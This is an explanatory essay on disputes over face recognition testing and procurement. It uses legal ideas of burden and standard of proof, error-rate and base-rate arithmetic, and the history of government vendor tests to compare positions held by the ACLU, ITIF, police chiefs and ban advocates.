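# Face recognition testing and procurement disputes, and the burden of proof for AI

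## What a burden of proof is and how face recognition is measured

Face recognition is software that compares images of faces to check or discover who a person is. Phones use it to unlock, airports to check travellers, and police forces to look for suspects. Governments have funded, tested and bought it since the 1990s. Over the same period, vendors, government testers, police, courts and civil-liberties groups have argued about how well it works, what harm it does, and who has to prove either. A police force may argue that its cameras can stay on until a critic shows that they cause harm, while the critic may argue that they should stay off until the force shows that they work. When there is little evidence, the choice between these positions often decides the outcome. Developers, outside evaluators and governments now have a similar argument over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose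 AI models at a given time.

### Burdens, standards and defaults

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim, and the party who bears it loses if it fails to do so. Courts have caused confusion by using the phrase for two separate duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence ends up closely balanced. The burden of production is the narrower duty to present evidence at a given point in the proceedings, regardless of who bears the burden of persuasion. Today, "burden of proof" on its own usually means the burden of persuasion.

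*Schaffer* began as a dispute between a family and a Maryland school district. Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities and speech-language impairments, and federal law entitled him to an individual education plan. The district offered him a place in one of two middle schools. His parents thought he needed smaller classes, so they enrolled him in a private school and asked the district to pay. After hearing three days of evidence, an administrative law judge found the case close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then put the burden on the district and sent the case back. The judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", or evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

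The Supreme Court eventually put the burden on whichever side seeks relief, here the parents. That is the usual rule in American civil cases, and the usual reason for it is that someone who wants to change the present state of affairs should bear the risk of failing to justify the change. The parents' best counter-argument was that a litigant should not have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. The majority accepted that school districts have a "natural advantage" in information, but said Congress had already dealt with it by giving parents access to the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagree with the school's own. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought that policy, convenience and fairness could justify a different allocation. The exchange matters for face recognition because the vendor has the algorithm, the police have the logs,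 and a critic often has no equivalent of the parents' right to inspect.

A court can also use the burden of production to make one side reveal what it knows without making that side prove it was not at fault. *Practical Aspects of Bailment Proof* (Brodkey, 1962) describes how this works when someone leaves a car at a garage and it comes back damaged or not at all. The owner shows that the garage took the car and failed to return it in good order. The garage, which had sole possession, must then offer some evidence of how it looked after the car, and will probably lose if it offers none. If it does offer evidence and the evidence on both sides is evenly balanced, the owner loses, because the owner still has the burden of persuasion.

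The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as established. American civil courts mostly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, the "preponderance of the evidence". Some cases require "clear and convincing" evidence. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) cites a survey in which federal judges put that standard at a probability of about 75% on average. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. People sometimes equate this with a probability such as 95%, though many commentators refuse to give a number.

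Finally, the default rule determines what happens when nobody has proved anything. During a dispute like the Schaffers', the child stays in his current placement. Kaplow contrasts new drivers, who may not drive until the licensing authority gives permission, with people going about ordinary life, who may continue unless the state makes a case for committing them to an institution. For face recognition, the default is either that use continues or that the law bars it. The default usually favours the side that does not bear the burden, but it need not. For example, a city could put the burden on its police by requiring them to prove within a year that their cameras work, but let them use the cameras in the meantime.

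### How much proof to require

There is a simple rule for choosing a standard of proof, and it rests on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a city must decide whether to allow a face recognition system. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the system is unacceptable. Let A be the cost of wrongly allowing an unacceptable system, and B the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable one. Allowing the system then has an expected cost of p × A, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

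p × A > (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to p > B / (A + B).

If a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal (A = 9 and B = 1), the threshold is 1/10, so the city should block the system once the chance that it is unacceptable passes 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. If A = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 90%, and the city should let the system run despite quite serious doubts.

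The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in a 1968 article. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, his rule is to convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg measures how bad it is to let a guilty defendant go free and Di how bad it is to convict someone innocent. This is the same as the earlier formula, with Dg in place of A and Di in place of B.

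The threshold of proof depends only on the ratio between the harm from wrongly approving a system and the benefit lost by wrongly refusing it. Kaplow points out that multiplying both by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged, so high stakes alone don't call for stricter proof, though people often say they do. A national camera network doesn't automatically need a different threshold from a single camera if the potential harm and the potential lost benefit grow in proportion. The threshold changes when one grows more than the other. Kaplow gives the example of a driving test, where an examiner should want to be much surer of an applicant who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence.

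The rule also shows that the burden and the standard partly substitute for each other. Requiring a critic to establish a 10% chance that a system is unacceptable is nearly the same as requiring the vendor to establish a 90% chance that it is acceptable. The two requirements lead to different outcomes when there is too little evidence to estimate p, which is common with a new technology, because whoever bears the burden then loses.

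The formula takes the system as given, and Kaplow shows that it fails where the prospect of a ruling changes what people do beforehand. A drug company decides how much research to pay for partly by how hard approval will be. Similarly, a vendor who expects to have to prove its product may test it more thoroughly or never build it, and neither effect appears in A, B or p. A deeper objection is to using probabilities as legal proof. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* argued that the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials had been greatly exaggerated, and that even accurate ones would conflict with other values of the legal process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a well-known puzzle in which ninety-nine of a hundred prisoners in a yard kill a guard. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people feel that this cannot be enough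 to convict him. The approach still has defenders. Günther's *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (2026) argues that judges should minimise expected "justice costs".

These worries are strongest when a court is judging a particular person, such as a suspect against whom the police offer a face match as evidence. They are weaker when a government is deciding whether to license or buy a system. That decision is more like choosing a medical treatment, Kaplow's own comparison, where nobody objects to weighing the odds against the consequences. In practice, though, the parties disagree about A and B, and a laboratory test can't determine how many missed suspects are as bad as one wrongful arrest.

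### From a face to a score

A laboratory can measure how often a face recognition system errs. In *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) divide a modern system's operation into enrolment and recognition. At enrolment, the system takes a picture of a known person, checks its quality, and extracts a compact numerical description called a template. The operator stores the template in a database, sometimes with the original photograph so that a human can check a match later. At recognition, the system extracts the same kind of description from a new picture and compares it with the stored templates. Each comparison produces a similarity score.

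Early templates recorded distances between features such as the eyes and the mouth. Current systems use neural networks, which learn what to record by training on millions of labelled photographs. One common training method gives the network three pictures, two of the same person and one of somebody else, and adjusts the network until the templates of the matching pair are closer together than those of the mismatched pair by a set margin. The resulting templates distinguish between people very well, but it is hard to tell which features of a face produced a given score.

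*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three tasks that use these scores. Verification compares one face with one claimed identity, as when a traveller presents a passport. Identification searches a database of many people for one face and returns a ranked list of candidates, assuming that the right person is in the database. A detective searching with a still from a shop camera usually doesn't know whether that assumption holds. In the watch-list task, the system compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, and most passers-by are not on it. The system has to decide whether each person is on the list and, if so, who they are, which typically makes this the hardest of the three tasks.

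To turn scores into decisions, somebody must choose a match threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Every threshold produces some false alarms and some misses, because some photographs of different people score higher than some photographs of the same person. Differences in age, lighting, pose and glasses lower the score for a true match, while resemblance between relatives or chance lookalikes raises the score for a false one. The false alarm rate is the share of people who are not the person sought but whom the system reports as a match. The miss rate is the share of people whom the system should match but does not.

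Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. In the 2002 vendor test, moving the threshold changed the results of the two best verification systems as follows.

| Impostors accepted | Genuine users accepted | Genuine users missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 18% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 96% | 4% |

All three rows describe the same software, so a salesman could truthfully quote 96% and a critic 82%. Phillips and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that lets everyone in, which accepts every genuine user but also every impostor. A detection rate therefore means very little without its false alarm rate. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001) records that the sponsors of an earlier government test had already run into this problem, with vendors and would-be customers quoting outstanding figures that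 were virtually useless without the details of the test behind them.

Choosing the threshold also means weighing how bad each of two mistakes would be. A police operator who sets it on a street camera trades missed suspects against stops of innocent people, and the harm of those stops falls on passers-by rather than on the operator.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even with a low false alarm rate, a watch-list system can produce far more false alarms than correct identifications, because so few of the people who walk past are on the list. The best system in the 2002 test detected and identified 69% of listed people at a false alarm rate of 1%. That test used a list of 300 people and good indoor visa photographs, so a system using street cameras at the time would probably have done worse. Even at the test's rates, if 10 of 100,000 passers-by were on the list, the system would correctly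 identify about 7 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | about 7 | about 3 | 10 |
| Not wanted | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

The system raises roughly 1,007 alerts, and about 7 of them are right. Although 99% of innocent people walk past without an alert, more than 99% of the alerts are wrong. Both figures are correct because the first is a share of innocent passers-by and the second is a share of alerts. Vendors tend to prefer the first figure and opponents the second, and a newspaper that prints only one will mislead its readers.

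Better detection would barely help, because a system that caught all 10 wanted people at the same false alarm rate would still be wrong in 99% of its alerts. Without better detection, half the alerts would be right only if the false alarm rate fell from 1% to about 0.007%, or if about one passer-by in 70 were wanted. The share of passers-by who are wanted is called the base rate.

Courts face the same arithmetic. Kaplow imagines a piece of evidence that turns up in 10% of cases where the defendant did the harmful act and 5% of cases where the act was benign. With 100 cases of each type, 10 of the 15 cases showing that evidence involve a harmful act. If there are only 20 harmful cases and still 100 benign ones, the figure drops to 2 of 7. The evidence is as good as before, but it no longer meets the civil standard.

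False alarm rates are now far lower than in 2002. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At the 2002 rate there would have been about 30,000. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, so correct alerts evidently far outnumbered false ones. The base rate still matters, though. In June 2026 Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, published the results of a British Transport Police pilot under the title *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*. The cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces, so the false alarm rate was again about 0.0003%, yet the only alert was wrong. One alert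 is too few to support a general conclusion. It is also unclear whether anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras, because a missed match produces no alert to count.

### From 1993 to 2026

The American government's Face Recognition Technology programme, FERET, photographed volunteers in 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, producing a shared collection that grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people (Raji and Fried, 2021, *About Face*). Companies soon had products on the market, and repeated inquiries from government agencies led the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office to set up the first Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000. A larger test followed in 2002. In 2014 researchers at Facebook published DeepFace, a neural network trained on four million images, which came close to human performance at deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Outside audits in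 2018 and 2019 found that commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and around the same time several American cities banned their own agencies from using face recognition. Accuracy kept rising, and Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13% in searches of visa photographs against a gallery of 12.4 million. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions. In Britain the Metropolitan Police defeated a court challenge to its live face recognition cameras in 2026, and its commissioner cited 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*).

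## Three positions on who must prove what

People who argue over government use of face recognition have mostly taken one of three positions. The positions differ on who must prove what and on what happens in the meantime.

| Position | What has to be proved, and by whom | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | Sellers and buyers must show that the system works, and then that its benefits outweigh the intrusion | Nobody uses it |
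| Use unless someone shows harm | Critics must show that the system does more harm than good | Use continues |
| No accuracy result is enough | Accuracy tests cannot justify the system, because an accurate one is dangerous too | Nobody uses it |

Few people hold any of these in a pure form, and some organisations have held two at once.

### Proof before use

After the attacks of September 2001, several American airports planned to add face recognition to their security cameras. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, opposed the plans. In a press release that October, the ACLU (2001) called for every intrusive new technology to go through a "two-step analysis". The first step is to ask whether the technology makes people safer. If it does, the second is to weigh the added safety against the loss of privacy and other freedoms. Barry Steinhardt, the group's associate director,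 thought face recognition so clearly failed the first step that the second was unnecessary.

Three months later Stanley and Steinhardt (2002), in *Drawing a Blank*, turned the first step into a burden of proof. Because widespread camera surveillance has social costs, they wrote, its proponents "must at least demonstrate that it will be highly effective" against terrorism and other crimes. In February the ACLU (2002) put it more bluntly: "The burden is on the technologists". Stanley and Steinhardt's "at least" meant that a system that proved highly effective would have earned only a serious discussion of whether its benefits were worth the intrusion, not approval.

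The case for putting the burden of proof on those who want to use face recognition resembles the civil courts' usual reason for putting it on whoever wants a change. Before the cameras, people could walk down a street without the police checking who they were. Stanley and Steinhardt pointed out that a camera can capture a face from over 100 yards away without the person's knowledge or consent. They also expected abuse. They acknowledged having no evidence of it in Tampa, Florida, where police had begun scanning passers-by in June 2001, but the *Detroit Free Press* had found Michigan officers using a police database to stalk women, threaten motorists and intimidate political opponents. They also expected the technology to be used for more and more purposes. It was used at the 2001 Super Bowl, supposedly to find terrorists, and within months Tampa police were using it to look for petty criminals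 and runaways.

The people selling or using these systems also had most of the evidence about them. The ACLU had to make requests under Florida's open-records law to learn how Tampa's cameras had performed.

Later supporters turned the demand for proof into detailed rules. For *The Perpetual Line-Up*, Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016) sent over 100 records requests to American police departments on behalf of a privacy centre at Georgetown University. They accepted that the benefits were real and police use was "inevitable", and said they did not aim to stop it. They wanted police to make every purchase conditional on tests of accuracy and bias, to repeat the tests in working conditions during the contract, and to avoid contracts in which the vendor disclaims responsibility for accuracy. They identified 52 agencies that used or had used face recognition, and found only two that had made a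 purchase conditional on accuracy. One vendor, FaceFirst, advertised 95% accuracy, but its contracts with a San Diego agency disclaimed liability for failing to meet that figure.

Garvie and colleagues also wanted the police to justify individual searches, with stricter requirements for more intrusive ones. An officer would need reasonable suspicion of a crime before running any search. Searching driving-licence photographs, which mostly show people who have done nothing wrong, would usually require a court order based on probable cause. Live scanning of a street would be a last resort in life-threatening emergencies.

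Three years later one of them wanted the default to be a moratorium. Garvie (2019), in *Statement of Clare Garvie*, told a committee of the House of Representatives that regulation had once seemed enough, but that the technology had turned out to be so powerful, pervasive and open to abuse that "we need to hit the pause button". Under the 2016 proposals, police could mostly have kept their systems while complying with new rules. A moratorium would require them to stop, and some places might never let them start again.

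The most awkward objection to requiring proof before use is that its supporters rarely say what would count as proof. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, raised this objection in *Banning Police Use of Facial Recognition Would Undercut Public Safety* (2018), which complains that nobody knows what error rate or level of bias the ACLU would accept. It adds that the ACLU had asked Orlando to shut down a police pilot meant to test whether Amazon's software could recognise officers on the city's cameras. If a critic demands proof and also opposes the trial that might supply it, nobody can meet the burden.

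That is a fair criticism of the ACLU, which asked for "highly effective" systems in 2002 without giving a number. It is a weaker objection to requiring proof before use, because a city can set a pass mark in advance and run a trial with volunteers in a closed building, where the cameras don't scan the public. Such a trial would not show how the system performs on a busy street, so supporters of proof before use have to decide how much of that uncertainty to accept.

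### Use unless someone shows harm

Visionics, the New Jersey company that made Tampa's software, defended the opposite rule early on. After the ACLU reported that the system had not correctly identified anyone, Visionics spokesperson Frances Zelazny said that perhaps no criminal had been in the area. According to Security Sales & Integration's *ACLU Says Facial Recognition Technology Invasive, Ineffective* (2002), Zelazny compared the software to an airport metal detector and said it "does not go and put handcuffs on anyone", since a human operator has to verify each match.

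The suggestion that no criminal was there shows why the burden of proof matters. When a system finds nobody, either it missed the people on the list or none of them walked past, and often nobody can tell which. Finding nobody therefore counts against the vendor if the vendor has to prove that the system works, but not if critics have to prove that it fails.

A better argument is that a human operator can check the system's matches. Steinhardt's *ACLU Says Manufacturer is Blaming the Messenger for Failure of Face-Recognition Technology* quotes a May 2002 Visionics news release claiming that operators could "easily" clear false alarms by looking at them. If so, a false alarm takes up a few seconds of an operator's time, whereas an unchecked one might lead to an innocent person's arrest. In the formula from the previous section, human checking lowers A, the harm from wrongly allowing a system.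 If it cuts A from 9 to 1 while B, the harm from wrongly blocking the system, stays at 1, the threshold for blocking rises from 10% to 50%, and critics would need much more evidence to justify blocking the system.

Steinhardt replied that an operator can quickly dismiss a man whom the software has matched with a woman, but not someone who really does resemble a suspect. His point grows stronger as software improves, because there should be fewer absurd matches, and a larger share of the remaining false ones should be lookalikes, whom a human is also likely to get wrong. Garvie and colleagues cite a study in which people without specialised training made the wrong decision about a match half the time, and they found only eight systems in which specialists reviewed the candidates.

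Police chiefs have put the burden on critics more openly. In February 2020, shortly after London's Metropolitan Police began using live face recognition operationally, its then commissioner, Cressida Dick, said that "it is for the critics to justify to victims of crimes" why the police should not use such technology lawfully (quoted in National Technology News, *Met commissioner defends facial recognition*). But Dick also asked the government for a legal framework in the same speech, as Thompson (2020) reports in *MPS commissioner calls for legal framework on police use of AI*. New York's police commissioner, James O'Neill, argued in an opinion piece that face recognition had proved its worth by generating leads, clearing the wrongly accused and identifying missing people, and that it would be an injustice not to use it (summarised in Biometric Update, *NY Police Chief argues facial recognition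 improves safety without infringing rights*).

Supporters of this position usually say that critics should compare the software with a person rather than with perfection. ITIF argued in 2018 that the standard should be doing better than humans do now. Police who can't use face recognition still have to find suspects using eyewitnesses and officers' memories. Castro (2020), in *Testimony of Daniel Castro*, told Congress on ITIF's behalf that people are often more biased than computers at recognising faces, especially those of other races. If that is right, a ban may lead to more wrongful arrests than the software would.

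The comparison is weaker when police use the software and the witness together. *Facial Recognition Surveillance Doesn't Necessarily Make You Safer*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, describes a case in which police showed an eyewitness a single photograph from a face recognition search and asked, "Is this the guy?" Because police didn't follow the proper procedure of showing the photograph among several others, the witness's answer was no longer an independent check on the software.

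A database search also creates a risk that a witness does not. If software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million driving-licence photographs would still return about 10 wrong people on average, all of whom may have been nowhere near the crime. The useful comparison is between whole investigations with and without the software, which a test of people against algorithms on pairs of photographs does not provide.

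Another argument is that some evidence comes only from use, so a rule that bars use until there is field evidence may prevent anybody from collecting it. No laboratory fully reproduces a street at night, with its crowds, bad angles and people looking at their phones. Dick made a similar point about public opinion. According to Big Brother Watch's notes on the speech (2020), Dick compared face recognition with fingerprints, DNA and CCTV, for which police had at first relied on the common law, and said that "sometimes you don't know what the public will support until you try it".

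But use produces good evidence only if somebody records the failures. The ACLU of San Diego points out that police can put their successes on television while hiding the rest. In 2014, for instance, Chicago police publicised the sentence of a robber, possibly the first offender anyone had caught with face recognition, but the public never learned how many false leads officers had followed in that case or others. People the police wrongly investigate may not know that software picked them out. As The Perpetual Line-Up's *A Risk Framework for Law Enforcement Face Recognition* puts it, "You can't challenge a search that you don't know about." If police may keep using face recognition until someone shows harm, a force that keeps poor records is safer from challenge than one that keeps good records.

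The burden of production, which required the garage in the previous section to give some account of how it cared for the car, suggests a partial remedy. A legislature could require police to log and publish their searches, false matches and resulting arrests, while leaving critics to prove that the harm outweighs the benefit. This would give critics evidence to work with while sacrificing much less than a ban would.

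Supporters also argue that delay harms people. ITIF's 2018 article credits face recognition with identifying the suspect in the shooting at the *Capital Gazette*, a Maryland newspaper, and with helping victims of human trafficking and child exploitation. ITIF (2020) called the benefits "well-proven" and most of the concerns "hypothetical". These victims belong in B, and critics who discuss only wrongful arrests leave them out. But a list of solved cases doesn't give the size of B either, because that depends on how many of the cases police would have solved without face recognition, and how much later.

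Castro's proposals are closer to those of Garvie and colleagues than either side's rhetoric suggests. Castro asked Congress to expand testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, and to set performance standards for any face recognition that the federal government buys, including error rates by age, race and gender. Vendors would then have to prove that their products met those standards before selling them to the government. The two sides disagree about what should happen outside federal sales. Castro opposed bans and moratoriums, opposed giving individuals a right to sue under a federal privacy law, and complained that lawsuits had surged in Illinois after the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs need not show harm.

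### No accuracy result is enough

Some opponents worry most about face recognition that works. In 2018, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, by law professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosopher Evan Selinger, called for an outright ban, which it compared to the international treaty against landmines. Their argument is mostly that the technology makes it cheap to follow people.

People cannot easily hide or change their faces, and a camera can capture one from a distance. Governments and companies already hold huge collections of named photographs, such as driving licences, mugshots and social media profiles, and cameras are already on streets and police uniforms. Connecting the two therefore takes little new equipment. Hartzog and Selinger think that a database built to identify people after an arrest could be used to search live video with "a few lines of code". A face also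 links what someone does online under their real name to what they do anonymously in the street. Until now people have had some privacy in public because nobody can remember many strangers' faces. Hartzog calls this protection "obscurity", and his later article *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* argues that only prohibition can preserve it.

On this view, greater accuracy can make face recognition more harmful. *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) argues that a completely accurate system might be more dangerous because "those in power will find it irresistible" and use it more often. Suppose a city scans 100,000 faces a day with a false alarm rate of 1%. It gets about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the police may well stop using the system. If better software cuts the rate to 0.001%, the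 police might install a hundred times as many cameras and scan 10 million faces a day. They would get only about 100 false alarms a day, but they could follow far more people through far more of their lives, a harm that the false alarm rate doesn't measure.

The harm may begin before anyone misuses the system, because people who think the police might identify them may stay away from a protest or a place of worship. Selinger and Hartzog quote Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 and held for almost 30 hours. Williams objected even to an accurate system: "I don't want my daughters' faces to be part of some government database."

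*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use "whether it is fully accurate or not". *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI* (Stark, 2019) argues that the technology has few legitimate uses and needs controls like those on nuclear waste.

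ITIF replies that such critics almost always argue from a slippery slope and rarely point to specific harm. There is at least one specific case. Garvie told Congress that after Freddie Gray died in police custody in 2015, police in Baltimore County ran photographs from the resulting protests through Maryland's face recognition system so that officers could arrest people directly from the crowd. The case does not establish that such use will spread wherever police have the software.

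A ban also covers uses to which the argument hardly applies. The argument is strong against cameras that identify everyone in a crowd, but much weaker against a gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport photo, or a detective who compares a picture of a bank robber with mugshots. *The Perpetual Line-Up* treats the detective's search as clearly comparable to checking fingerprints from a crime scene. Castro mentions an app that helps people with face blindness recognise their friends, and notes that San Francisco's ban on government use accidentally covered city employees' iPhones. The scholar Judith Donath has argued for laws that prohibit harmful activities whatever tool someone uses.

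Hartzog and Selinger agree with Donath about almost every other digital technology. They make an exception for face recognition because they don't believe its harmless uses will stay separate from the harmful ones. Each harmless use adds cameras and databases, gets people used to being recognised, and gives companies a reason to lobby for more. They call informed consent, the usual safeguard in privacy law, a "spectacular failure" because nobody has time to manage every request for their data. In their 2019 *New York Times* op-ed, they add that a warrant requirement would restrain the police but not shops, employers or neighbours, who could pass on what they found.

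Their case for a total ban therefore depends on a prediction that legal limits will fail. The case would be weaker if, for example, a country restricted police to searching mugshots for serious crimes and the restriction held for 20 years. In 2019 they allowed that suitable policies might one day justify lifting a ban, though they doubted it. By 2020 they saw "no future" in which people would be better off with the technology. On the 2019 view, supporters of face recognition could in principle still win the argument, but only by showing that the rules work rather than that the software works.

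### Why accuracy objections expire

In 2001 the ACLU could cite a NIST study in which software comparing posed photographs taken 18 months apart failed to recognise the same person 43% of the time. The 0.13% miss rate in the previous section comes from a different task, so the two figures don't form a single trend. Still, the 43% figure is no longer evidence that face recognition doesn't work.

Opponents who argue that a technology is useless, so there is no need to debate whether it is desirable, have no argument left once it becomes useful. The ACLU took this risk in February 2002, when it called a full weighing of dangers and benefits "beside the point" while the software was so unreliable. This was a reasonable reply to an airport about to waste its money, but it put off the harder argument about surveillance while police went on building systems. By 2016 Garvie and colleagues counted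 more than 117 million American adults in police face recognition networks.

The Tenth Amendment Center, which opposes the expansion of federal power, asked how opponents of face recognition can "fight its proliferation once it improves" if their main argument is that it is inaccurate.

Objections to racial bias have the same weakness, and the remedy can make surveillance more extensive. In Truthout's *Face Surveillance Is a Uniquely Dangerous Technology*, the interviewer repeats a story that the Chinese state responded to poor performance on darker-skinned faces by buying an African country's driving-licence database. Whether or not the story is true, collecting more faces is an obvious way to reduce bias. Castro recommended a milder version to Congress, in which NIST would build more diverse collections of images for training and testing. The result should please somebody whose only complaint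 was unequal error rates, but not somebody who objected to surveillance, because the system would now work on more people.

Some objections about accuracy would remain even if the software improved. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, when police search with surveillance images of people who are not cooperating. Officers can also misuse good software. Garvie found that New York police, looking for a man suspected of stealing beer, had searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because they thought the two looked alike. A better algorithm would have been better at finding people who looked like Harrelson, not necessarily the suspect. *A Forensic Without the Science*, from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, therefore evaluates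 the reliability of the whole process, including the quality of the images and the judgment of the officers. Better training and stricter rules could eventually answer these objections too.

Arguments based on a lack of documented harm can also become outdated. ITIF called most concerns hypothetical in an article published on 16 June 2020. Eight days later, the *Washington Post* published Williams's account of his wrongful arrest in Detroit.

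The ACLU protected its case against improvements in the software by arguing that face recognition was dangerous whether or not it was accurate. *Drawing a Blank* had already made part of this argument, warning of "Orwellian dangers" as well as poor performance. By 2021, the ACLU's *How Face Recognition Fuels Racist Systems of Policing and Immigration* argued that even a perfectly accurate system would harm communities of colour by serving institutions that were already racist. In January 2024, the ACLU told the federal government that every publicly known wrongful arrest from a false match had been of a Black person, and noted its repeated calls for a federal moratorium (ACLU, 2024). *Face Recognition and the 'Trump Terror'* (Stanley, 2025), written more than twenty years after Stanley co-wrote the Tampa report, still lists both inaccuracy and "dragnet surveillance" among the technology's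 faults.

The combined argument is that police will stop and arrest innocent people if the system fails, and the government can track everyone if it works. Better software makes the first danger smaller and the second larger, so improvement alone can't refute the argument. This is logically sound, but it makes the demand for proof harder to take at face value. Under the two-step analysis of 2001, a system that proved effective would have gone on to a real weighing of its benefits against its harms. If the ACLU would now oppose the system whatever its accuracy, a police force might reasonably ask why it should run the test. Only a bad result could then settle the matter, and the ACLU would have done better to say so from the start.

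One can accept the dilemma without supporting a ban. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024) calls face recognition a "double-edged sword", dangerous in one way when it works poorly and in another when it works well. But the group presents these as dangers of using it without strong rules and safeguards. Arguing from these dangers to a ban also requires Hartzog and Selinger's prediction that the rules will fail.

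### The questions that divide them

Evidence could move people on some of these disagreements, while others are about who should bear a risk. They come down to six questions.

- Can a benchmark settle whether a system works? Castro wants the government to test more systems and set standards from the results. The ACLU of Missouri warns that a test score doesn't easily generalise to a claim that a system is safe.
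- Does a good benchmark result hold in the field? Those who want proof before use will ask for tests at the site itself, which may require some use before the proof is complete.
- Who sets the terms of an outside audit? When the ACLU tested Amazon's software in 2018, it counted matches above a confidence score of 80%, while Amazon recommended 99% for police. ITIF's *ACLU Claims About Facial Recognition Are Misleading* (2019) objects to a repeat of the test because the ACLU still would not share its data.
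- Who must look for failures? Police have the logs, but they have little reason to search them for evidence against their own system.
- Who is able to show harm? A rule that allows use until someone proves harm is only as good as the injured person's chance of learning what happened.
- What is the default when nobody has proved anything? Someone who thinks a missed murderer is worse than a wrongful stop will tend to let the cameras run, and someone who fears permanent surveillance will want them off, even if the two agree about every test result.

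## What independent tests of vendors could settle

Before setting up its own vendor test in 2000, the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office looked for existing tests of the dozens of face recognition systems on sale. According to Blackburn and colleagues, who ran the new test, no existing test was both open to the public and large enough to trust completely.

The vendors' own figures were little help. A vendor would typically quote very low rates for both false acceptances and false rejections, but the two rates need not have come from the same threshold, so a buyer might never get both at once.

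Even a matching pair of figures depends on the photographs used in the test. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a fingerprint reader would give quite different results for coal miners and office workers, and that lighting, cameras and ageing have similar effects on face recognition. Yet people routinely compared results from vendors tested on different sets of photographs. The office decided to give every vendor the same photographs.

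### Unseen photographs and three stages of testing

It already had much of what it needed from FERET, which it had started in 1993, when very few people thought the technology would ever be useful in the field. Until 1997 it used FERET to pay for research, build the shared collection of photographs described earlier, and evaluate laboratory algorithms.

The office gave researchers a third of the collection to develop their software on and kept the rest for testing. By 2000 more than 100 outside groups had the development set, but nobody outside the government had used the test photographs. A developer who has the test photographs can adjust the software until it does well on them, and the score is then a poor measure of how well the software will recognize other people.

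Sequestered photographs also become less useful as results accumulate, because developers start to learn the properties of a collection and can tune their software to it. Blackburn and colleagues therefore compared vendors only on photographs taken since the last FERET evaluation. They used the older photographs to measure the field's progress, and reported the best score on them without naming the vendor.

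Jonathon Phillips, who had led the FERET work, set out the principles of such tests with three co-authors in a February 2000 article. The tester should have no stake in the result, the test data should be new to the software, and the tester should publish the procedure so that others can repeat it. The test should also be neither too easy nor too hard, because nobody can tell the systems apart if they all score 99% or all score 5%.

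The same article proposed testing in three stages:

- A technology evaluation runs competing algorithms on the same stored images. The comparison is exact, but it leaves out the camera, the crowd and the operator.
- A scenario evaluation tests complete systems, each with its own camera, on live volunteers in a staged setting. Each system now gets slightly different pictures, so the comparison is less exact but closer to real use.
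- An operational evaluation takes the best performer to the site where the buyer wants to use it, for an extended trial before the purchase.

The office had learned from a small trial in 1998 how a vendor might dispute a result. The trial was meant to find out whether face recognition could control entry to a federal building. Navy engineers borrowed one vendor's system, timed with a stopwatch how long it took to recognise someone at various distances, and moved the settings from one extreme to the other. They never explained their method to the vendor. When the vendor got the system back, it saw the settings from the last run and complained that the engineers had not tested the product at its best. It offered to bring another system, repeat the trial with its own data and plan, and write a report that could replace the government's. The office did not take up the offer because the project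 had already ended for other reasons.

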